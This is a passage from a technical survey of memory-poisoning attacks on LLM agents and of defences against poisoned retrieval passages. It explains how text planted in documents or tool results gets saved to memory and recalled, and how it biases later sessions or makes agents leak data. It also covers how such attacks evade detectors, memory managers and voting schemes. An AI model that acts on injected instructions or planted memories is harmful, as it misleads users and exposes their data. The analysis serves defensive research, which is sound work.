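A long record of failed attacks is evidence only about the attackers who tried. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts and concluded that training against injections does seem to make them much harder, but still advised against deploying a system in which one success could do irreversible damage. If the 6,000 attempts were independent and typical of future ones, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05% per attempt. Willison objects that a more sophisticated attacker might not resemble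 those who made these attempts.

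## What if the planted text is saved to memory?

In the repeated attempts counted so far, the agent had to read the attacker's text each time. An assistant with persistent memory may need to read it only once, because it can save a note based on the text and load that note in later sessions, when the original email or web page is no longer in the context.

### How assistants save and recall notes

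Assistants save notes in two main ways. According to *Hidden in Memory*, the model behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can call a memory tool while it answers the user. In other systems, such as those built on the open-source package Mem0, a second model called a memory manager reads the exchange afterwards and decides what to keep.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, list four triggers for saving to memory. An agent may save something because it encounters an explicit request to remember it, or because its system prompt tells it to keep anything relevant. It may also summarise the conversation when the context fills up or the session ends, and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In each case, the model's context mixes the user's words with documents and tool results, so an outsider's text can influence what it saves.

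Assistants differ more in how they recall notes. (Recall here means bringing saved notes back into the context, not the ratio k'/N defined earlier.)

| Method of recall | Example | When a poisoned note reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Load all notes at the start of a session | ChatGPT, HERMES | Every session |
| Search by similarity and return the top k | Mem0 | When it ranks in the top k for the user's request |
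| Let a separate model pick the relevant notes | Roughly how Claude works | When that model judges it relevant |
| Search only when the agent asks | OpenClaw | When the agent searches and finds it |

HERMES and OpenClaw are agents that handle files, email and similar work. The entry for OpenClaw follows Dash and colleagues, but *Hidden in Memory* lists OpenClaw among the systems that load everything. The two papers may have studied different versions or settings.

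However it was saved, a note can affect a conversation that the attacker knows nothing about. In an example from *Hidden in Memory*, text on a marketing page causes the assistant to save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, and the note then biases its shopping advice. Damianakis and Psounis's ranking gives automatically saved notes no authority. But Dash and colleagues say that current agents have no robust way to track where a note came from, so the model may mistake a stranger's claim about the user for the user's own preference.

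### Writing, recall and use

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, split such an attack into three stages. The assistant must write the attacker's claim to memory, recall it in a later session, and then use it. Once the assistant has read the planted text, the attack success rate in one later session is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr(\text{written}) \times \Pr(\text{recalled} \mid \text{written}) \times \Pr(\text{used} \mid \text{recalled}).$$

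The rates in this table are invented to show how the stages combine.

| Invented example | Writing | Recall | Use | ASR in one later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request is close to the attacker's subject | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 60% |
| The request is about something else | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 9% |

By the formula used earlier for repeated attempts, a 5% chance of success per session adds up to about 64% over 20 independent sessions.

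However, sessions that share a memory are not independent, because the poisoned note is written only once. In the second row, 10% of users never get the note, so the success rate cannot exceed 90% however many sessions there are. For the other users, the chance per session is 0.15 × 0.7, or 10.5%. Over 20 sessions this gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.895²⁰), or about 80%. Treating the sessions as independent, each with the full 9% chance, would give 86%.

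The stages also interfere with one another. Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to recall lowered the rate at which it was written to memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Recall was 93.1% when the researchers put the original text straight into memory, but 77.9% after the memory system had rewritten it. Chang, Bao and colleagues found that text added to help retrieval in the email assistant also changed whether the model complied.

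Zang and colleagues then tested an attacker who practises on copies of agents and never contacts the victim's agent. They used 300 tasks, GPT-5.4, three agent frameworks and four memory systems, and planted the text in one of three items returned by a tool. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 73.4% of cases, compared with 0.35% without an attack. In 76.1% of cases it saved a note that preserved the attacker's aim. If every success depended on such a note, about 96% of these notes worked, and in nine tenths of the failures the agent had not saved one.

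The attack still succeeded 58 to 64% of the time when the attacker had not practiced on the victim's framework, memory system or models. But the later questions always came from the subject area the attacker had prepared for.

The model saved planted text to memory less often when that text made up a smaller share of the context. When the tool returned nine honest items along with the planted one, the model saved the planted text 52–61% of the time, down from 75–83% when the planted item was alone. The attack's overall success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%.

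### Related and unrelated requests

*Hidden in Memory* tested how much the later request matters. Its attacker controls a document that the user shares with the assistant, but cannot see the memory or the later conversation. The study paired documents of 15 kinds, including news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false notes, 500 meant to change what the assistant says and 200 meant to change what it does with tools. The later requests were either close to the attacker's subject or unrelated to it. A separate model picked which notes to recall.

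The table covers the notes meant to change what the assistant says. The first three columns of figures are for related requests, with about 100 cases per model.

| Model | Writing | Recall | Use | Overall, related request | Overall, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 0.0% |
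| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 1.0% |

Most of the drop for unrelated requests happens at recall, which fell to between 4.5% and 7.2%. Even when the model saw an unrelated note, it seldom used it. The researchers think a poisoned note works best when it looks like useful background to the task, such as a preference or a constraint.

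For notes meant to change the assistant's actions, overall success with related requests was 60 to 66% for four of the models and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet saved only three of the 100 notes but acted on all three, so its protection came almost entirely from not saving the notes. In a separate test, the researchers put poisoned notes into memory themselves. Sonnet acted on 60% of those it recalled for related tasks, and the other models acted on 79 to 89%. The 60 to 89% range in the paper's abstract is this conditional rate, which leaves out failures to save or recall a note.

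Notes meant to leak data were among the hardest to get assistants to save, but once saved, they were the notes most models acted on most often, in 44 to 67% of all agent tests.

The researchers also tried their attack by hand on assistants that the public uses. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These figures are a poor guide to how often such attacks would work in general, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded. In the main test, Sonnet 4.6 saved 64% of the first kind of note and under 7% of the second. The results do show that the attack can work outside the researchers' own setup.

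### Who decides what to save

A separate memory manager made poisoning harder in most of these tests. For notes meant to change what the assistant says, the rate of saving to memory fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Sonnet 4.6. The manager received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the attacker's claim had to appear in the reply, and the manager then had to select it for saving.

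The choice of manager made a large difference. In *Hidden in Memory*, five small models acted as manager for the same conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's claim in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. An operator who picks a cheap model for this background job may not realize that the choice affects security.

Operators can also tell the assistant not to save anything at a document's request. The best-tuned instruction of this kind cut GPT-5.4's writing rate from 99.4% to zero and Kimi K2.6's from 95.0% to 6.2%. When the attacker adapted to the instruction, the rate rose to 2.6% on GPT-5.4 and 64.6% on Kimi. A similar instruction did not stop the assistants from honouring ordinary requests to remember something.

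Such an instruction targets planted commands, so a false claim that reads like an ordinary fact may still get saved. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 84% of attacks that contained an explicit instruction or trigger, but only 42.5% of those that looked like legitimate content.

### Loading everything or searching

Dash and colleagues compared OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark has 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack. After each task, they checked whether the attacker's claim was in memory, then made a related request in a new session to see whether the claim changed the agent's behaviour. The last row of the table is calculated from their results, with equal weight for each kind of attack.

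| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the attacker's claim | 34% | 67% |
| Claim affected the later session, if saved | 17% | 65% |
| Both | 5% | 43% |

The paper calls the first row the attack success rate, a term that elsewhere usually refers to the final effect. By the first row alone, HERMES looks about twice as vulnerable as OpenClaw, but it is about eight times as vulnerable when both stages are counted.

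HERMES saves more freely than OpenClaw and summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the model always sees them, while OpenClaw recalls notes only when it calls its search tool. The two differed most in how often they saved false facts that fit the agent's own rule about what to keep. HERMES saved these 64.5% of the time and OpenClaw 8.3%.

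The two agents differ in both saving and recall, so the comparison can't show how much automatic loading alone contributes. The results may also change with another model. In some tests, including those with email and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the planted text directly, labeled as external data, instead of having the agent fetch it.

*Hidden in Memory* gives a cleaner comparison because it tests different recall methods on the same notes. For unrelated requests, loading every note gave overall success rates of 0 to 5% for what the assistant says and 0 to 11% for what it does. When a separate model chose the notes, the ranges were 0 to 1% and 0 to 5%. Even with every note loaded, the models ignored most of the unrelated ones.

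With 40 to 60 notes in memory and k set to 15, similarity search recalled 34 to 44% of the unrelated notes about what to say. With k set to 5, it recalled 3 to 6%. It recalled at least 98% of the notes about what to do at either setting, because they resembled the requests people make of agents.

The paper estimates that search could give an overall success rate of up to 27.5% for unrelated agent requests, which is probably too high. This estimate, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assumes that Gemini uses 41.7% of the notes that search recalls, but that rate comes from about a dozen notes that a model had already picked as relevant. When the researchers loaded every note, Gemini used 10.6% of them and overall success was 7%. Search also recalled practically every note, so its overall success rate should be close to 7% too.

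Recalling fewer notes (a smaller k) also limited the attack when the request was related. In Zang and colleagues' tests, overall success was 34 to 39% when the agent recalled one note and 67 to 73% when it recalled five, with little gain after that. Setting k to 1 doesn't stop the attack, though, and it gives up most of the benefit of memory.

### Competing memories

A poisoned note usually shares the memory with legitimate ones, which early tests often left out. MINJA, an attack from 2025, reportedly got its text into memory more than 95% of the time and changed later answers more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Its attacker is an ordinary user who types questions into an agent whose memory many users share, rather than an outsider who plants a document.

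Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested MINJA under less idealised conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answered questions about hospital patients, and the attack tried to make it answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. They used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the attack. The honest notes in the table were six earlier exchanges, two of them about the same patient.

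| Memory before the attack | Notes recalled | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six honest notes | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six honest notes | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six honest notes | 10 | 38% | 27% |

When the agent recalled three notes, having six honest notes in memory almost stopped the attack. Recalling more brought the poisoned notes back in, because such a small memory soon ran out of honest notes that closely matched the question. In document search, by contrast, retrieving more passages mostly added clean ones.

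Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a hospital system with millions of records, but their test doesn't establish that. Only two of the six notes concerned the patient in question, and an agent might rarely choose any of a million notes about other patients over the planted text. Their agent also chose notes by counting the character changes needed to turn one text into another, which favours notes with the same patient number over notes with the same meaning.

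Zang and colleagues found that honest notes gave much less protection. Their 73.4% success rate came from memories that already held 1,000 honest notes, including the correct answers, and the rate was still 59 to 69% with 3,000. Unlike MINJA's attacker, theirs had prepared the text against a local memory full of competing notes on the subject. A crowded memory therefore seems to protect well against text written without regard to competing notes, but only modestly against text written to beat them.

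### Five memory systems over many sessions

The tests above mostly check one later session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang of the *RAGSTRESS* tests) followed agents through as many as 60 sessions. It joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences in which each task is a new session and only the memory carries over. The attacker's text appears once, usually in the result of a tool call in the first session, and every later task is ordinary.

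The table covers task sequences that stay within one area, such as banking or travel. The agent was GPT-5.6-Luna, and the planted text was tuned for each memory system. The last column is calculated from the published rates. The sequences averaged 7.6 tasks after the first.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Saved | Recalled in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected | Affected tasks per affected sequence |
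|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% | 4.7 |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Letta | Layers, with a core section that stays in the context | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% | 7.0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% | 4.0 |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% | 3.4 |

Graphiti saved the attacker's text every time, but the text affected the fewest later tasks there. Graphiti stores whole episodes and returns only short facts about relations, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out the poisoned part. The systems differ in how they save text, how they recall it and how much they can return, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

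Letta's results show how misleading it can be to assume that tasks are independent. At a rate of 46% per task, a sequence of average length would almost certainly be affected at least once if that were true, but only half of the sequences were. In those, nearly every later task was affected. For a user of such a system, a rate of 5% per session might therefore mean a 5% chance of trouble in all 20 sessions, rather than the 64% chance of trouble in at least one that independence would imply.

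In the longer sequences, which mixed the four areas, the attack weakened over time on every system except Letta. On Letta, it kept working in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the text was planted, which is consistent with Letta having a core memory section that the model sees every time.

Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the first task. The share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, previously the most persistently affected system, had no affected tasks, possibly because the existing notes influenced what it promoted to its core section. Memora still had at least one affected task in 45% of sequences, and A-MEM in 31%.

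These rates look far lower than the 59 to 69% that Zang and colleagues measured with 3,000 notes in memory, but every question in that test was about the attacker's subject, while most tasks in the mixed sequences had nothing to do with it. Both results fit the pattern in *Hidden in Memory*, where success depended mainly on how close the later request was to the attacker's subject.

### Deletion, review and months of use

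In these experiments, no user finds and deletes a poisoned note. MemoryDojo's results suggest that deleting the note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record also carries the attacker's aim. In the tests with tuned text, among the later tasks in which the agent recalled any poisoned note, 37 to 63% involved at least one that the agent had written or altered after the original. Deleting the original immediately would prevent these later notes, but deleting it after a month might leave them in place.

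Some systems automatically merge or remove notes that contradict each other. Of the eight defences that Zang and colleagues tried, this one helped most, lowering the attacks' overall success rate from 67–73% to 41–48%. It depends on memory already holding an honest note on the same point, so it doesn't remove a false preference about something the user has never mentioned.

The tests also leave out user review. Many users would probably notice an odd note if the assistant showed it to them, but they may get no warning when an attack fails. In *Hidden in Memory*, when the attack aimed to save a note about what to say, GPT-5.5 ignored the planted text without comment in 97% of the cases where it saved nothing. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly in 42% of its cases, often telling the user what it had found in the document.

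Automatic review did badly in a small test. Sunil and colleagues built a filter that gives each note a trust score before saving it, based partly on a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate notes, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. All 54 had the highest possible score, so raising the threshold would not have removed them.

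Even the longest tests only simulate months of use. Zang and colleagues added 100 later sessions to a system that gives older notes less weight. Overall attack success was 57 to 66% when the new notes were unrelated to the attack and 49 to 59% when they were on the same subject. Ordinary users also change their minds, correct the assistant and return to a subject after long gaps, which would change the assistant's memory in ways that neither these sessions nor MemoryDojo's 60 reproduce. Whether a poisoned note would fade or be copied over months of ordinary use probably depends on how often the user returns to its subject.

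## Can a system tolerate a known number of poisoned passages?

Filters and detectors miss some planted text, so some researchers assume that the attacker controls k' of the k retrieved passages and design the system to answer correctly anyway. If this works, the operator doesn't have to recognise the poisoned passages, but the protection depends on the attacker controlling no more than k' passages.

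### Answering from each passage alone

The best-known design of this kind is RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues. It runs the model once on each retrieved passage, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. With ten passages, one poisoned passage can spoil only one of the ten answers. The software then combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, it can simply count votes. In free text, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG counts keywords. It counts each word at most once per answer and keeps the words whose count reaches the threshold

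$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$

where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone, in alphabetical order.

With the default settings for short answers ($\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 3$) and nine answers, the threshold is 1.8, so a word must appear in at least two answers to be kept. This removes a false word that comes from a single poisoned passage, but two poisoned passages that agree on a word get it through. Tolerating two requires higher thresholds, which also remove more keywords from clean passages. With five answers or fewer, the threshold drops to 1 or below, and one poisoned passage is enough to get a false word through.

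A second version of RobustRAG generates longer texts. At each step, it adds up the probabilities that the separate runs of the model give to each possible next token. A probability can't exceed 1, so k' poisoned passages can add at most k' to any token's total. If the honest passages favour one token by a wide enough margin, the attacker can't change which token is chosen.

### A vote among ten answers

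Suppose that of ten isolated answers, seven are right, two give the same wrong answer, and one is "I don't know". In the worst case, each poisoned passage replaces one that gave the right answer and adds a vote for the wrong one.

| Poisoned passages (k') | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Right |
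| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Wrong |

The right answer starts five votes ahead and each poisoned passage cuts the lead by two, so the right answer still wins with k' poisoned passages as long as 2k' < 5, meaning at most two.

Attackers can't always choose which clean passages they replace, because planted passages normally push out the lowest-ranked ones. If those gave the two wrong answers and the abstention, three poisoned passages leave a vote of 7 to 3, and the right answer still wins. Xiang and colleagues' test for a vote accounts for this by dropping the k' lowest-ranked clean passages and checking that the winner's lead among the rest is greater than k'.

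The keyword rule is weaker than a vote in one respect. At 7 to 2, the keywords of both answers pass the threshold of 1.8, and the model receives both names without their counts. It then has to choose between them using what it learned in training.

### What the certificate covers

Xiang and colleagues also prove how RobustRAG behaves in the worst case, a property called certified robustness. To certify a question, they need its correct answer and its clean passages. They drop the k' lowest-ranked passages, collect answers from the rest, and sort the keywords in those answers into three groups: those that survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those that the attacker can push over the threshold. They then run the model on every combination of keywords from the third group. If there are too many combinations, they count the question as uncertified.

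If the correct answer appears in every response, the question is certified for that k'. An attacker with k' passages can't remove the correct answer from the response, even one who knows the whole system and chooses the passages' content and rank. The response could still also name a false answer, because the scoring checks only that the correct one appears.

Xiang and colleagues certified 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26 to 38% of short-answer questions when one of ten passages was poisoned. Each test used 100 questions, with passages from Google Search. The weaker keyword rule may explain part of the gap, but choosing from a list is also easier than writing an answer.

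Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG with Mistral 7B had a certified accuracy of 38% and a measured accuracy of 72% under each of two known attacks. Its accuracy against the best possible attacker would be between 38% and 72%. Certified accuracy fell as k' grew and reached zero at five poisoned passages out of ten.

An operator can't certify a live question this way without knowing the correct answer and which passages are clean. In a plain vote, the operator can at least check whether the lead is greater than 2k'. If so, k' poisoned passages can't have changed the winner, although the winner may still be wrong.

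The proof also covers only the final answer. If the separate runs of the model could call tools, a planted instruction could make one of them send an email before the vote.

### Why the attacker must hold a minority

Suppose five passages say that the answer is A and five say that it is B. An attacker may have planted the passages for B when A is true, or the passages for A when B is true. The ten passages are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the passages must give the same answer both times and be wrong in one of them. The problem is worse if the attacker controls more than half of the passages.

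A system can escape this argument by using information from outside the passages, such as the model's own knowledge or the identity of each source. Xiang and colleagues use neither the model's knowledge nor the passages' rank and date, because they reason that a system with reliable knowledge of its own wouldn't need to search, and that attackers can manipulate rankings and dates.

Only honest passages that answer the question count towards the majority, and there may be far fewer of them than k. In the collection that Bin Munir and colleagues used, a clean search placed only 18% of the relevant passages in the top five. If just two of ten retrieved passages contain the answer, two poisoned ones can tie the vote, though they make up only 20% of the passages.

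### Questions that need several passages

Isolation works badly when no single passage contains the answer. To say which of two film directors was born first, a model needs both birth dates. If those are in different passages, a model that reads one passage at a time can only guess or abstain.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in *RAGSentinel* while testing their own defence. The table shows accuracy without any attack, first for an undefended system and then for RobustRAG.

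| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71%, 64% | 73%, 57% | 82%, 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78%, 67% | 76%, 55% | 86%, 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69%, 63% | 71%, 55% | 77%, 76% |

The loss is 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, whose questions span multiple articles, and at most 11 points elsewhere. RobustRAG also gave less protection on HotpotQA, where one PoisonedRAG passage among ten succeeded on 23 to 34% of questions, compared with 3 to 18% on the other two sets. This is probably because more of the isolated answers are "I don't know", which lowers the keyword threshold.

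Results depend heavily on implementation. Bin Munir and colleagues wrote a simplified version of RobustRAG. With the same majority setting, it answered 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly in one test and 53% in a smaller test. They couldn't explain the difference.

Operators can recover some accuracy by giving the model small groups of neighbouring passages instead of single ones. In one test, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy and still left some questions certified. But ten passages make only four such groups, and one poisoned passage spoils its whole group. The passages needed to answer a question must also be in the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

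Extra model runs also take time. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system in Xiang and colleagues' tests with ten passages. Bin Munir and colleagues counted 31 to 36 model calls per question with fifty passages.

### Voting during the search

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) object in *RAGPart & RAGMask* that real searches rarely return enough passages that each answer the question alone, and that running a large model for every passage takes too much computation. They move the vote into the search step, where the models are smaller.

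RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the embeddings in every combination of a few fragments, runs a separate search for each combination, and returns the documents that come up most often. If an attacker adds a short string to make a document rank highly, the string affects only some of the fragments, and averaging dilutes its effect. RAGMask, the companion method, hides one stretch of a document at a time and deletes any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the document's match with the question.

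The RAGPart paper uses N for the number of fragments in a document and k for the number in a combination, so its conditions on N and k don't limit how many passages an attacker plants or how many the search returns. RAGPart builds on an earlier method whose guarantee holds if fewer than (N − 1)/2 fragments are poisoned, which allows one poisoned fragment in a document of five. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails when the search returns several documents, because a poisoned document can then be returned without winning most of the searches. Returning only one document would restore the guarantee, but it could make the system much less useful.

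In tests with two collections, four retrievers and four kinds of attack, both defences reportedly lowered the share of questions for which the search returned a poisoned document, and did so consistently. This measure does not count wrong answers. The attackers in these tests made unrelated documents retrievable by adding text to them. Averaging would probably lower the score of a planted passage less if it discussed the question throughout, since every fragment would match.

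### Finding the passages that agree

Two methods from 2026 look for a consistent majority among the retrieved passages and then run the model once. Both have proofs, but they cover less than RobustRAG's.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible subset of three passages from the eight retrieved, which gives 56 subsets. They turn each subset into a list of numbers and find the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. The answering model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of those three passages. The proof requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poisoned passages. In general, for k retrieved passages and subsets of size $s$, the condition is

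$$\binom{k-k'}{s} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{s}.$$

With one poisoned passage among eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the default setting tolerates one poisoned passage. For subsets of three and a large k, the condition holds as long as the attacker controls no more than about a fifth of the passages, whereas a simple majority rule would tolerate nearly half.

The proof limits how far an attack can move the averaged embedding, measured as an angle, but the limit is loose. It averaged between 0.84 and 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees) in the main tests, and two unrelated embeddings are 90 degrees apart. Tan and colleagues say that their guarantee holds even when clean and poisoned passages have very similar embeddings, but their appendix concludes that the chosen subset is clean only if the two kinds are separated.

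In practice, PRA-RAG did better than its proof guarantees. With twenty passages, four of them poisoned, and subsets of five, only 28% of the subsets are clean, yet attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. Something other than the majority condition must have helped. Perhaps the poisoned passages were easy to tell apart from the rest. But on HotpotQA under attack, Mistral 7B answered 37% of questions correctly with PRA-RAG, compared with 56% with RobustRAG.

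Quan and colleagues' method, RAGSentinel, uses a small separate model to measure how each passage shifts that model's internal state when it reads the question. It subtracts the shift that all the passages share, finds a robust centre of what remains, and drops the passages furthest from it. At most half of the passages reach the answering model. Quan and colleagues prove that none of these is poisoned if k' is less than k/2, the honest passages agree closely with one another, and every poisoned passage is clearly separated from the honest ones. They describe this separation as the case in which the method should work, and don't claim that every false passage meets the condition.

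The other conditions also get harder to meet long before the attacker controls half the passages. The proof limits how far the attacker can move the centre, and that limit is proportional to $k/(k-2k')$. With ten passages, this factor is 1.25 for one poisoned passage, 1.67 for two, 2.5 for three and 5 for four. The experiments show the same pattern. With up to two poisoned passages, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. At about four out of ten, wrong answers began to outnumber right ones.

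### A defence without a proof

TRIS, a defence by Bin Munir and colleagues, groups the retrieved passages by similarity and keeps the largest group, then removes passages whose opening words copy the question. An optional third step uses a language model to remove passages that contradict its own knowledge.

On Natural Questions with k = 50, attack success against the TRIS defence was 0%, 8%, 10%, 6% and 8% for one to five planted passages, respectively. It was 4% each for 6, 10, 15 and 20 planted passages. TRIS kept attack success at or below 10% throughout this test, in which the attacker controlled at most 40% of the passages.

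The defense did worse in other settings, with attacks succeeding 14% of the time on HotpotQA. When attackers reworded the copied question, their success rate on Natural Questions rose to 32%, and adding the third step lowered it to 15%.

With k = 5, attacks succeeded 85 to 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few passages. A simpler reason may be that five planted passages can fill all five places. TRIS falls back to the unfiltered set if the filters reject every passage, so even perfect detection would then give the model five poisoned passages.

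The table compares the main test of each method. The two success columns give the range across question sets, and across models and attacks when a test used more than one.

| Method | Condition on the attacker | Poisoned passages in the main test | Success, undefended | Success, defended | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG (short answers) | Outnumbered by useful honest passages | 1 of 10 | 37–97% | 3–15% | The right answer appears |
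| PRA-RAG | More than half of subsets clean | 1 of 8 | 18–48% | 0–3% | The embedding moves a limited distance |
| RAGSentinel | Fewer than half, and clearly separated | 1 of 10 | 24–65% | 3–11% | The model reads no poisoned passage |
| TRIS | None stated | 5 planted, k = 50 | 64–87% | 3–14% | No proof |

The three methods with proofs were tested mainly with a single poisoned passage. Their success rates come from different models, attacks and scoring rules, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

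### One planted passage and five

A defence that works against one planted passage may fail against five, and the reverse can also happen. Dahal and Xiong tested several defences on the same questions with k = 5. The table's first two rows count answers that contain the attacker's target. The last two give the share of answers that a judge model classified as endorsing the target, among the 79 questions for which it returned a verdict on both defences.

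| HotpotQA | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks caught by a score-based detector | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Answers with the target, before and after TrustRAG | 60, then 60 | 96, then 32 |
| Target endorsed with keyword aggregation | 38% | 71% |
| Target endorsed with TrustRAG | 11% | 10% |

The detector looks for uneven similarity scores, so it misses five planted passages that score alike. Changing the model that answers the questions, the length limit on passages or the similarity measure did not fix this. Keyword aggregation, adapted from RobustRAG, also fails with five planted passages because the attacker then holds the majority.

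TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then uses the model's own knowledge to resolve conflicts, so it doesn't depend on an honest majority. With five planted passages, it prevented 65 answers containing the attacker's target and introduced one. Five passages that make the same false claim are probably also easier for its filter to detect than a single passage.

With one planted passage, TrustRAG prevented 20 answers containing the target and introduced 20 others, so string matching shows no benefit. But most of the new ones mentioned the target without endorsing it, and endorsement fell from 35 answers in 100 to 11. On Natural Questions, it fell from 42 to 7. It is less clear whether TrustRAG's answers are still useful, because the judge could not determine whether 147 of its answers to 200 clean HotpotQA questions were correct.

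The instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence made things worse. With one planted passage, it raised endorsement from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

An attacker who knows which defence is in place can choose how many passages to poison accordingly. Operators could use several defences together, and Bin Munir and colleagues suggest filtering passages with TRIS before RobustRAG combines the answers. RobustRAG's proof would then apply to the poisoned passages that the filter misses, but nobody can prove a limit on how many it will miss.

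### What keeps k' small?

Xiang and colleagues rely on the search engine being trustworthy, and Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of the results would cost too much. Neither claim is based on a count of the passages attackers control. The cost argument looks weak for collections that outsiders can add to freely. Zou and colleagues' five short texts took almost all of the five places in the results, and Chang, Bao and colleagues paid 21 cents to get one planted text retrieved.

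A limit on k' must depend on something an attacker can't easily multiply. One option is to check who supplied each passage and let each owner supply at most one. In the earlier email example, this would limit a sender who fills all ten places to one, which a vote could usually tolerate. The same rule may help on the web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages but only 285 hosts, about 34 pages per host.

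Such a cap applies to each identity, so an attacker could regain all ten places by using ten free email addresses. Identities that take effort to get, such as employee accounts or established websites, give a firmer limit, although an attacker can hijack one. A company could also treat all unknown outside senders as a single voter, but an honest new supplier would then share a vote with spammers.

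Owners are also a better unit to count than passages. When a system searches chunks, one planted document can fill several places in the results. A defence that isolates owners instead of chunks would count that document once rather than several times.

Removing duplicates is easier than checking owners but also easier to evade. Bin Munir and colleagues tested five planted passages with independently written false claims, placed at the top of the context. Without a defence, these succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 70% for passages built from a shared template, a difference of one question out of 30. When they reworded the copied question, the retriever still returned almost all the planted passages, and the filter that looks for copied questions removed almost nothing. Deduplication would therefore stop careless attackers but would not set a limit on k'.

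Counting copies of the same text as one source can still make the honest count more accurate. If eight news sites reprint the same agency report, a vote counts that one source eight times. If the report were wrong, the vote would produce a wrong answer that looked very secure, even without an attacker.

The tolerable k' also varies between questions within one product. A company's files might contain twenty independent documents about its holiday policy and two about an old contract. If the search returns both contract documents and nothing else relevant, one poisoned passage loses the vote 2 to 1, and a second one ties it.
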